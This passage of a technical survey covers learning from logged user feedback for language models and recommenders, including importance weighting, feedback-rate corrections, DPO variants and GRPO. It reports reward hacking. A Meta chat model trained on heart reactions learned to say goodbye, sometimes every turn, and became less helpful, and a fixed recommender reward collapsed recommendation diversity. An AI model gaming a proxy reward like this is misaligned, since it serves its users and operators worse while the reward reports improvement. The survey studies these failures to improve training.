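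The users' ratings barely reflected translation quality. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). Another three annotators agreed with only 42% of a sample of user ratings, mostly the high ones. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that users may have been reacting to the product, its picture or the purchase. But rating the titles was also hard for the annotators, since the first three barely agreed with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12).

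The second kind of feedback came from searches. A Spanish query was translated into English, the search engine found matching products, and the user saw their titles translated into Spanish. When a user clicked on a title, the researchers scored its translation by the share of the query's words it contained. After they removed searches in which the query translation or the search itself had probably gone wrong, 164,065 examples remained, 15% of the original data.

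The initial network was trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs that included no product titles. The table gives BLEU scores against professional-style references for 1,000 titles.

| Training | Star-rating log | Search log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Self-normalized objective | 28.19 | |
| The same with randomized ratings | 28.19 | |
| With a reward model | 28.41 | |
| Imitating all logged translations | 31.98 | 31.89 |
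| Imitation plus a reward for overlap with the logged translation | 34.47 | 34.39 |
| The same, using only translations with the best feedback | 34.35 | 34.17 |
| Imitation plus a reward for each query word | | 34.52 |

Learning from the star ratings was no better than learning from noise. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the ratings, compared with 0.88 for the same kind of model trained to predict simulated BLEU scores. Training with the star-rating reward model raised the predicted reward by 1.5 points on a scale of 100 without improving the translations, because the model overrated translations with serious mistakes.

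Almost all of the 6-point gain came from imitating eBay's older system, and that imitation needs no user feedback. Training on only the five-star translations worked no better than training on all of them. The simulated results of Lawrence and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how much real ratings can improve translation.

Training on search feedback with the query-word reward raised the share of query words that appeared in translated titles from 46% to 68%. Imitation alone reached 63%, and the logged translations had 65%, so the new model surpassed the old one on this measure. Training optimized the same measure, though the test used other queries.

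This reward avoids the counterfactual problem because the operator can use a query to score any translation of the title, including those that no system ever displayed, whereas a star rating applies only to the translation the user saw. The operator therefore needs neither propensities nor a learned reward model. The imitation term is still necessary, because without it the model would learn to write only the query words.

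### Choosing prompts by the sentences they produce

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small policy that chooses a prompt for it. For example, when a film service asks the model to describe a film, the policy might add a word chosen for the user. The action $a$ is one of perhaps 1,000 prompts, the frozen model writes a sentence $s$, and the log records whether the user clicked. Because the operator picks the prompt from a list, it can record exact propensities.

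Ordinary IPS treats prompts as unrelated. Suppose the logging policy chose uniformly among 1,000 prompts, and the new policy always uses one of them. Only about 8 of 8,000 records then contribute to the estimate, each with a weight of 1,000. But many prompts lead to nearly the same sentence. If 100 prompts, including the one the new policy uses, produce similar sentences, about 800 records are informative, and each needs a weight of only 10.

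The method of Kiyohara and colleagues, Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), puts this into practice with a kernel $K(s,s')$, a function that is large when two sentences are similar. The probability of writing something close to $s$ is

$$\pi(\phi(s) \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi}[K(s,s')],$$

and DSO uses the ratio of these smoothed probabilities as the importance weight:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(\phi(s_i) \mid x_i)}{\mu(\phi(s_i) \mid x_i)}\; r_i\,\nabla\log\pi(\phi(s_i) \mid x_i).$$

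A simple way to compute this is to sample a prompt from the new policy and use it to generate a sentence with the frozen model. If the sentence resembles a logged one, the prompt receives credit for the logged reward in proportion to the similarity. This credit is divided by $\mu(\phi(s_i) \mid x_i)$, which can be estimated by sampling sentences from the old policy or by fitting a model once before training.

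DSO also has a weaker support condition than IPS. The old policy need not have tried a prompt, as long as it sometimes produced similar sentences.

Grouping similar sentences introduces bias, mainly because their rewards can differ. If the chosen prompt's sentences have a true average reward of 0.6 but the whole group of 100 prompts averages 0.5, the group-based estimate will be 0.5. The variance falls because the weights no longer vary among prompts that lead to similar sentences. A wider kernel groups more sentences together, which lowers the variance further but increases the bias.

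In a synthetic test with 1,000 prompts, DSO did better with 500 records than IPS, reward modeling and two combinations of them did with 8,000. In a second test, Mistral-7B wrote film descriptions from 1,000 prompts, each a word related to films, genres or culture. With 50,000 records, DSO's average improvement over descriptions written without a prompt was about five times that of the other methods.

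No user read these descriptions, however. The researchers trained a reward simulator on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, pairing each film with a general description. The ratings reflect opinions of the films, and the eBay study shows how far real reactions to a text can differ from simulated ones. The approach is still promising for language models because it does not treat each text as a separate action.

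### An estimator for diverse preferences

*Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses IPS in a method called POPE, which rewards a model both for the popularity of each response and for covering the range of responses that people like.

The evidence for POPE is weak. Like WPO, it replaces the probability of a response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. These means do not cancel as propensities do, so the estimate is no longer unbiased. The logged responses in the main experiments are reviews that people wrote on Amazon and Reddit, so they have no true propensities. One of the main measures of success is the estimated policy value, which POPE trains the model to maximize. The other results are mixed. Phi-3.5 mostly improved, but Llama 3's helpfulness score on Amazon film reviews, which the paper describes as increasing, fell from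 29.2 to 25.5.

### A chat model trained on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model at Meta on reactions from production users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a response with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers fitted a reward model to a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, treating the rest as negative examples. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to produce responses with high predicted rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety, using a KL penalty.

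They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The model learned to say goodbye because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their predicted helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals.

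Importance weights would not have prevented this. They correct for how often the system chose a response (the propensity), but the problem here is how often users react to one (the feedback rate). Suppose 90% of users like a factual answer and 0.1% of those give it a heart, while 60% like a friendly farewell and 0.3% of those give it a heart. The answer gets hearts 0.09% of the time and the farewell 0.18%, so a model trained to treat silence as dislike learns to score the farewell higher, even with unlimited data and perfect propensities.

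Before this training, the reward model's average scores for ten other models had a correlation of 0.95 with their observed changes in the rate of hearts. The reward model therefore predicted hearts well, but it may not have measured satisfaction, because differences in the feedback rate affect both the scores and the rate of hearts.

### Correcting for who gives feedback

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model the two causes of a reaction separately. Their main example is copying a response, which happens only if the user likes it and is also inclined to copy. If $q$ is the chance that the user likes the response and $f$ is the feedback rate, the chance that a user who did nothing liked it is

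$$\frac{q\,(1-f)}{1-qf}.$$

When $q$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.5, silence lowers the chance that the user liked the response from 90% to 82%. When $f$ is 0.001, the chance stays at almost exactly 90%, so silence gives almost no information. The method estimates $q$ and $f$ with two small networks and labels each response that received no reaction with the resulting probability.

The method's weakness is that only the product $qf$ can be estimated from the log. If 90% of users like a response and 20% of those users copy it, the log looks the same as if 30% like it and 60% of those copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but their training objective treats the two networks symmetrically, so swapping $q$ and $f$ would fit the log equally well. They report more accurate reward models on three public datasets, using feedback they simulated.

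Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) face the same ambiguity in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* when they estimate the share of satisfactory responses from thumbs up and thumbs down. In their simulations, the plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that estimated the feedback rates from the log alone were wrong by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough outside knowledge of how often thumbs-ups arrive and how much more common thumbs-downs are reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

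A pilot study of a health-coaching system, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), corrects for both probabilities at once. Its estimator for user satisfaction is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[\hat r(x_t,\pi) + \frac{m_t}{\hat f_t}\,w_t\,\big(r_t - \hat r(x_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r(x_t,\pi)$ is the predicted reward under the new policy, $m_t$ is 1 if the user left a rating and 0 otherwise, and $\hat f_t$ is the estimated feedback rate. This is the doubly robust estimator with a second weight. The old propensities were missing, so the researchers estimated them too. That was feasible because the policy chose only a tool and a style for each turn, and a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of the importance weights. With a feedback rate of 0.1%, as for Meta's hearts, the second weight alone would be about 1,000.

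| Work | Corrects for how the system chose the response | Corrects for who gave feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | No | No |
| Kiyohara and colleagues | Yes, with known propensities | Not needed in the simulation |
| Han and colleagues | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes, with an estimated feedback rate |
| Morandi and Viswanathan | No | Yes, with outside knowledge |
| Health-coaching pilot | Yes, with estimated propensities | Yes, with an estimated feedback rate |

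### Conversations, edits and advertisements

A user's next message can also serve as feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on about 50,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The trained models scored higher on tests of general alignment and instruction following, and slightly lower on mathematics and coding. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracts 186,000 judgments from the same collection. Its reward model matched or beat conventional reward models trained on preference pairs, and improved as the number of users grew.

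Outsiders cannot compute importance weights for either dataset because they cannot obtain the probabilities that GPT-4 gave its responses. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) acknowledges that an exact correction would require these probabilities and that interaction logs lack them. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) also notes that the logging policy is often unknown. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) avoids training on GPT's text by keeping only the WildChat users' messages and having a Llama model write new responses, but the users wrote their follow-up messages in reaction to GPT's responses.

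Edits provide something closer to a preference pair, made up of the model's draft and the user's corrected version. Because the user wrote the corrected version, it may be text that the model would almost never produce. An edit may also reflect personal taste. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) allows for later users who differ from those in the log. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) studies edits to clinical documentation and warns against treating every edit as correct.

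Advertising logs can contain comparisons between texts, because advertisers on Facebook often test several texts for the same advertisement. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses each text's click rate to train a reward model for a text generator. Comparing versions of one advertisement cancels much of the effect of the product and its picture, which was not possible with eBay's star ratings.

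### What commissioned comparisons avoid

Developers who pay raters can require a judgment on every pair, so they don't have to interpret missing feedback or account for how often people give it. The same rater also sees both responses to a prompt, so the rater's generosity doesn't affect the comparison. In a user log, a generous person may approve of a poor response while a strict one ignores a good response, which makes the poor response look better. Averaging over many users would help, but only 34% of the rated eBay titles had more than one rating.

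Developers can also choose the prompts when they commission comparisons. Meta's users gave hearts mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. After training, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. A model trained repeatedly on such logs could drift further toward serving the people and uses that produce the most reactions.

Paid raters' judgments may not match what users want, which is why Han and colleagues turned to user feedback. An operator that keeps using its own logs could at least record the probability its model assigns to each response when generating it, as asynchronous training systems already do. To deal with the feedback rate, it could ask a random sample of users for a rating. This would control who is asked, but some of those users would still not answer.

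## Recommenders built on language models and trained by preference optimization

Recommender researchers have also borrowed methods from language model training. They fine-tune a language model to generate the next item for a user and then improve it with DPO or a related method. The logging policy is again a recommender, often an older system of unknown design, and the log usually contains only the items that people chose.

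### Items as short sequences of tokens

The simplest encoding of an item is its title. For example, the prompt lists the films a user has watched, and the model generates the title of the next one. Many larger systems instead use a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*, describe a system at Meta that represents each Facebook Groups post as three codes. A network first turns the post into a vector. The first code identifies the nearest entry in a list of 2,048 reference vectors. The system subtracts that entry, looks up the remainder in a second list to get the second code, and does the same again for the third. Posts with similar content tend to share their first codes. For example, Mother's Day and Father's Day greetings had the same first code but different second ones. The language model learns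 the codes as new words and computes a post's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its three codes.

Short item IDs largely remove the problem that long texts cause for importance weights. If every token becomes 5% more likely, the weight is about 1.16 for a three-token ID and about 17,000 for a 200-token response. Short IDs also let researchers calculate the probability of every item in a moderately large catalog.

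### One chosen item against several others

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, extended DPO to compare one chosen item with several rejected ones. Their method, S-DPO, replaces the Bradley-Terry model with the Plackett-Luce model, in which the chance that the chosen item $a_+$ comes first is

$$\frac{e^{r(x,a_+)}}{e^{r(x,a_+)} + \sum_j e^{r(x,a_j)}},$$

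where the $a_j$ are the rejected items. Substituting DPO's formula for the reward makes $Z(x)$ cancel again. With $\rho(a) = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\rho(a_+)^\beta}{\rho(a_+)^\beta + \sum_j \rho(a_j)^\beta}\right].$$

This is the DPO loss when there is only one rejected item. With several, the loss pushes each one down in proportion to its share of $\sum_j\rho(a_j)^\beta$. If three rejected items have ratios of 1, 1 and 4 and $\beta$ is 1, the third gets two thirds of the push. Chen, Tan and colleagues see this as an automatic focus on hard negatives, the items the model is most likely to recommend by mistake. However, the ratios compare the model with its reference, so they all equal 1 at the start of training, when an item the model strongly favors gets no more weight than one it is very unlikely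 to recommend.

In the main tests, Llama 2 7B had to pick the right item from 21 candidates, 20 of them random. On the music dataset LastFM, it was right 63.4% of the time after DPO with one rejected item, 64.1% after DPO with three, and 64.8% after S-DPO with three. On MovieLens, the corresponding figures were 49.5%, 49.5% and 52.6%. The paper also reports larger gains, of 11% to 47%, but these are relative to an earlier recommender with different supervised training. With Mistral 7B on LastFM, S-DPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning (78.2% against 78.3%), and DPO reduced accuracy to 74.2%.

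The word "rejected" is misleading here. Chen, Tan and colleagues drew the rejected items at random from those the user had not interacted with, and the datasets record what people rated or played, not what they saw. The user may therefore never have seen a "rejected" item, whereas a paid rater sees the response they reject.

A random item from a large catalog is seldom one the user would have loved, so labeling it as rejected is seldom a bad mistake. The risk is greater when developers pick rejected items that the model already ranks highly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, used the DPO loss to train a recommender on product histories, pictures and descriptions. Always rejecting the highest-scoring item other than the chosen one worked only slightly better than rejecting a random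 item. Drawing the rejected item at random from the top 50 worked best. They attribute this to the first method repeatedly penalizing items the user would have liked but had not seen.

Adding more rejected items does not always help either. S-DPO kept improving up to 15 rejected items, the most that Chen, Tan and colleagues tried. In *DynamicPO*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar loss that weights all rejected items equally. They found that beyond a certain number of rejected items, accuracy fell sharply even though the training loss kept falling. Most rejected items were already easy to tell from the chosen one, and they dominated the updates. Meanwhile, the share of rejected items that were at least as likely as the chosen one under the model rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. The proposed remedy concentrates on these difficult items, but they are also the most likely to be things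 the user would have wanted.

### How preference training can amplify popularity

A short calculation shows what random rejected items do to the learned policy. Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the distribution of chosen items in the log and $q(a \mid x)$ the distribution from which the developer draws rejected ones. With unlimited data and a policy that can set each item's probability separately, the S-DPO loss is lowest at

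$$\pi(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\left(\frac{p(a \mid x)}{q(a \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the log records clicks, $p$ is proportional to $\mu(a \mid x)\,r(x,a)$, the chance that the old system displayed the item times the chance of a click. Supervised fine-tuning has already trained the reference policy to imitate $p$, so when $q$ is uniform and $\beta$ is 1, the value used for S-DPO, the new policy is proportional to $p^2$. It therefore includes the square of the propensity as a factor, whereas IPS divides by the propensity.

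Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example are items, with their true rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 as click rates.

| Policy | A | B | C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.528 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on clicked items | 66% | 33% | 0.8% | 0.532 |
| S-DPO, random rejected items | 80% | 20% | 0.01% | 0.520 |
| S-DPO, rejected items displayed but not clicked | 57% | 43% | 0.4% | 0.542 |

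When the rejected items are chosen at random, A gains probability because the old system displayed it so often, even though B is better. If they are instead items that users saw and skipped, $q$ is proportional to $\mu(1-r)$. The propensity then cancels in $p/q$, so the policy moves toward B. A log of displayed items is therefore useful even without exact propensities.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, make a broader argument that DPO strengthens accidental patterns from the environment in which the log arose. In their example, COVID-19 lockdowns raised demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment at the same time, so a model may wrongly infer that people who want one want the other. If such an environmental feature $E$ is more common among chosen items than among rejected ones, DPO raises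 the weight $w_E$ that the model gives it. Their bound on the resulting error is

$$2C\,|w_E|\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p_{\text{train}}(E \mid x),\,p_{\text{test}}(E \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $C$ is a constant and TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the feature's distribution has changed since training. This is an upper limit, so it shows how large the damage could be, not that it will occur. The direct evidence concerns popularity. When Zhao and colleagues divided items into five groups by popularity, DPO led to more recommendations from the most popular groups and fewer from the least popular.

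The CausalDPO correction clusters the training examples by the model's internal representations, treats the clusters as stand-ins for the unknown environments, and penalizes differences in the model's output between clusters. It does not use propensities. Training takes about 20% longer than with DPO.

Across three datasets whose test data differed from the training data, CausalDPO beat the best competing result by 17.17% on average. The paper's table implies average gains of 22% on Yelp, 16% on MovieLens and 13% on Book-Crossing, though the text gives 24% for MovieLens. The absolute numbers are small because ranking the whole catalog is much harder than picking one item out of 21. On Yelp, CausalDPO put the right item among its first ten recommendations for 1.53% of users, compared with 1.02% for the best competitor, 1.01% for a conventional recommender without a language model, and 0.76%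 for S-DPO.

### Better first results, worse candidate lists

Many platforms use a generative recommender only to preselect candidates, which a separate model then ranks. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that send 100 candidates to the ranking model at Pinterest and 1,000 or more at Taobao. But developers tend to measure the benefit of reinforcement learning on the first ten results.

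Chen, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five sets of Amazon reviews and then trained it with GRPO. For each user, the model proposed 16 items. If the logged next item was among them, it received a reward of 1 and the other 15 received penalties, which were larger for items the model ranked higher. Otherwise, every reward was zero. The researchers then ranked the whole catalog for each test user. In the table, NDCG@10 measures how high the user's next item appears in the top ten results, and the last three columns give the percentage of users whose next item was in the top 500.

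| Dataset | Items | NDCG@10, before and after GRPO | Top 500, supervised | Top 500, GRPO | Top 500, GRPO with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 3,459 | 11.59 → 12.55 | 52.84 | 47.69 | 52.14 |
| Industrial | 3,686 | 9.05 → 9.48 | 53.23 | 51.72 | 53.63 |
| Beauty | 12,101 | 2.48 → 2.86 | 37.16 | 36.67 | 37.39 |
| Toys | 11,924 | 2.72 → 3.12 | 35.18 | 35.14 | 35.60 |
| Sports | 18,357 | 1.90 → 1.91 | 29.88 | 29.21 | 30.11 |

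The loss is large on Office and modest elsewhere. On Toys it nearly disappears at 500 candidates but is 0.6 points at 200. But the ranking changed a lot on every dataset. Between 14% and 22% of the correct items in the supervised model's top 500 dropped out.

The KL-penalized objective is not the cause. If $p(a \mid x)$ is now the true probability that item $a$ comes next, the item's average reward is $p(a \mid x)$, and the KL solution multiplies its probability under the supervised model by $e^{p(a \mid x)/\beta}$. One item can overtake another only if its $p$ is higher, so every item that enters the top $K$ is more likely to come next than every item that leaves it. The expected hit rate therefore cannot fall for any $K$.

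Actual training differs from this ideal because it has only one logged item per user, updates only the sampled items, and uses one network for everyone. Suppose black ink is among the 16 proposals for each of 100 users and is the logged next item for five of them. Suppose also that the other 95 users' logged items are among their proposals. Ignoring the extra penalties for highly ranked items, GRPO gives each user's logged item an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, and every other item about −0.26. Ink's advantages sum to $5 \times 3.87 - 95 \times 0.26$, or about −5, even though it was the right answer for five users.

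The network generalizes, so ink also becomes less likely for similar users. If one of these users is about to buy ink but the model does not propose it, all rewards are zero and nothing pushes ink's probability back up. At the start of training, the proposals included the logged item for only 11% to 42% of training examples, depending on the dataset.

Three experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers removed either the positive or the negative advantages. With only positive ones, the top-500 hit rate on Office rose by 1.2 points, but the gain at the top of the list disappeared. With only negative ones, the hit rate fell by 19 to 21 points on Office and Industrial. Negative examples therefore cause both the gain at the top of the list and the drop in hit rate.

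The second experiment used DPO with one rejected item per user. Drawing that item from the supervised model's own top candidates lowered the top-500 hit rate on Office by 4.1 points, with no gain at the top of the list. Drawing it at random from the whole catalog hardly changed the top-500 hit rate (+0.3), though shorter lists lost up to 2.2 points. Random rejected items thus do little damage to a long candidate list, even if they favor popular items.

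For the third, the researchers used only the supervised model to add up the advantages each item would receive. These totals predicted where training would do harm. The hit rate fell by 27.4 points among Office users whose next item had one of the most negative totals, and rose by about 3 points among those whose next item had a positive total.

The remedy leaves GRPO unchanged and adds a penalty that covers items the model did not propose, because GRPO's own KL penalty covers only the proposed ones. For each user, it samples 16 such items, mostly similar to the proposed ones, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 under both the supervised model and the new one. The added penalty is the KL divergence from the supervised model's distribution to the new model's. On Office, it recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 lost points and kept the gain at the top.

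All of these hit rates measure how well a model predicts logged choices. An item the user would have preferred but never saw counts as a mistake in both training and testing. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (2026) instead uses logs from the current recommender to estimate the reward a new generative one would earn. It assumes both systems choose from the same pool of items and does not cover changes that could introduce items with no support in the logs.

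### When reinforcement learning adds nothing

In Meta's study of Facebook Groups posts, the supervised model's ten suggestions included the user's next post 6.67% of the time. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the figure was 6.51%. A second reward, which gave more credit for ranking the right post higher, led to the same figure.

Li, Liu and colleagues give two reasons. First, a three-token answer has no long chain of reasoning for reinforcement learning to reorganize, and supervised training already provides the correct token at each step. Second, the sampled answers so rarely included the right post that about 95% of groups contained no success and gave the model nothing to learn from. The model barely changed, and its final KL divergence from its starting point was below 0.006.

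The second reason is more convincing. Chen, Yang and colleagues also used three-token IDs, but their model improved at the top of the list, and far more of its groups contained the right item. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) also identifies groups that never reach the right item as an obstacle, and adds hints to help the model find it.

Li, Liu and colleagues suggest giving partial credit to answers whose first codes are correct. Rewards would then vary within most groups. Partial credit might also soften the penalties on plausible alternatives, since items with similar content share codes.

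### A simulator in place of missing feedback

Tencent instead used simulation to address the limits of its logs for advertisements on Weixin Channels, its short-video service. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *GPR* that a log records only what the old policy did, which leaves many potentially valuable advertisements untried. They built a simulator from recent snapshots of the production system, including copies of the models that predict clicks and purchases. For each request, the generative recommender proposes about 40 advertisements, and the copied models score them by expected revenue and other goals.

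The simulator records the probability of every choice, so training can use importance weights and limit their effect. However, these weights cannot correct the scores.

On a normalized scale, the average simulated score was 0.241 before this stage, 0.244 after DPO and 0.263 after Tencent's reinforcement learning method, HEPO. The score of the best proposal per request rose from 0.620 to 0.666 with DPO and to 0.762 with HEPO. DPO's preference pairs also came from predicted rewards, so these results do not compare logged feedback with simulated feedback.

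The simulator moves the problem of missing actions from the recommender to the prediction models. Those models learned from advertisements that earlier systems displayed, but they must score ones that those systems might never have chosen. This is what Sachdeva and colleagues call regression extrapolation, and the recommender may learn to propose unfamiliar advertisements that the models overrate. Zhang and colleagues caution that gains in simulation do not translate directly into revenue.

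In live tests, the first version of GPR, which used DPO and a new architecture, raised the value of goods sold by 2.11% over the existing system. Replacing DPO with HEPO added another 0.70%. The simulator's scores were therefore accurate enough to be useful, at least for the advertisements that this policy showed.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, measured one way such scores can mislead. They used a fixed conventional recommender as the reward for a small language model. On Amazon's Beauty data, the number of different items that the language model ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. Accuracy hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop. On Sports, the number fell from 840 to 169. The conventional recommender's own recommendations were more varied, with 3,407 different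 items ranked first on Beauty.

Much of the problem came from each item's average score across all users. Training on that average alone left 32 different top items on Beauty, while subtracting it from the reward raised the number to 1,830. Compared with the original reward, the subtraction made accuracy slightly lower on Beauty and slightly higher on Sports.

Once a generative recommender is running, its operator can train it on users' reactions to the items it shows instead of on predicted rewards. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the video platform Kuaishou did this with its second-generation system. In one live comparison, training with a reward model raised watch time by 0.54%, and training on real feedback raised it by 0.61%.
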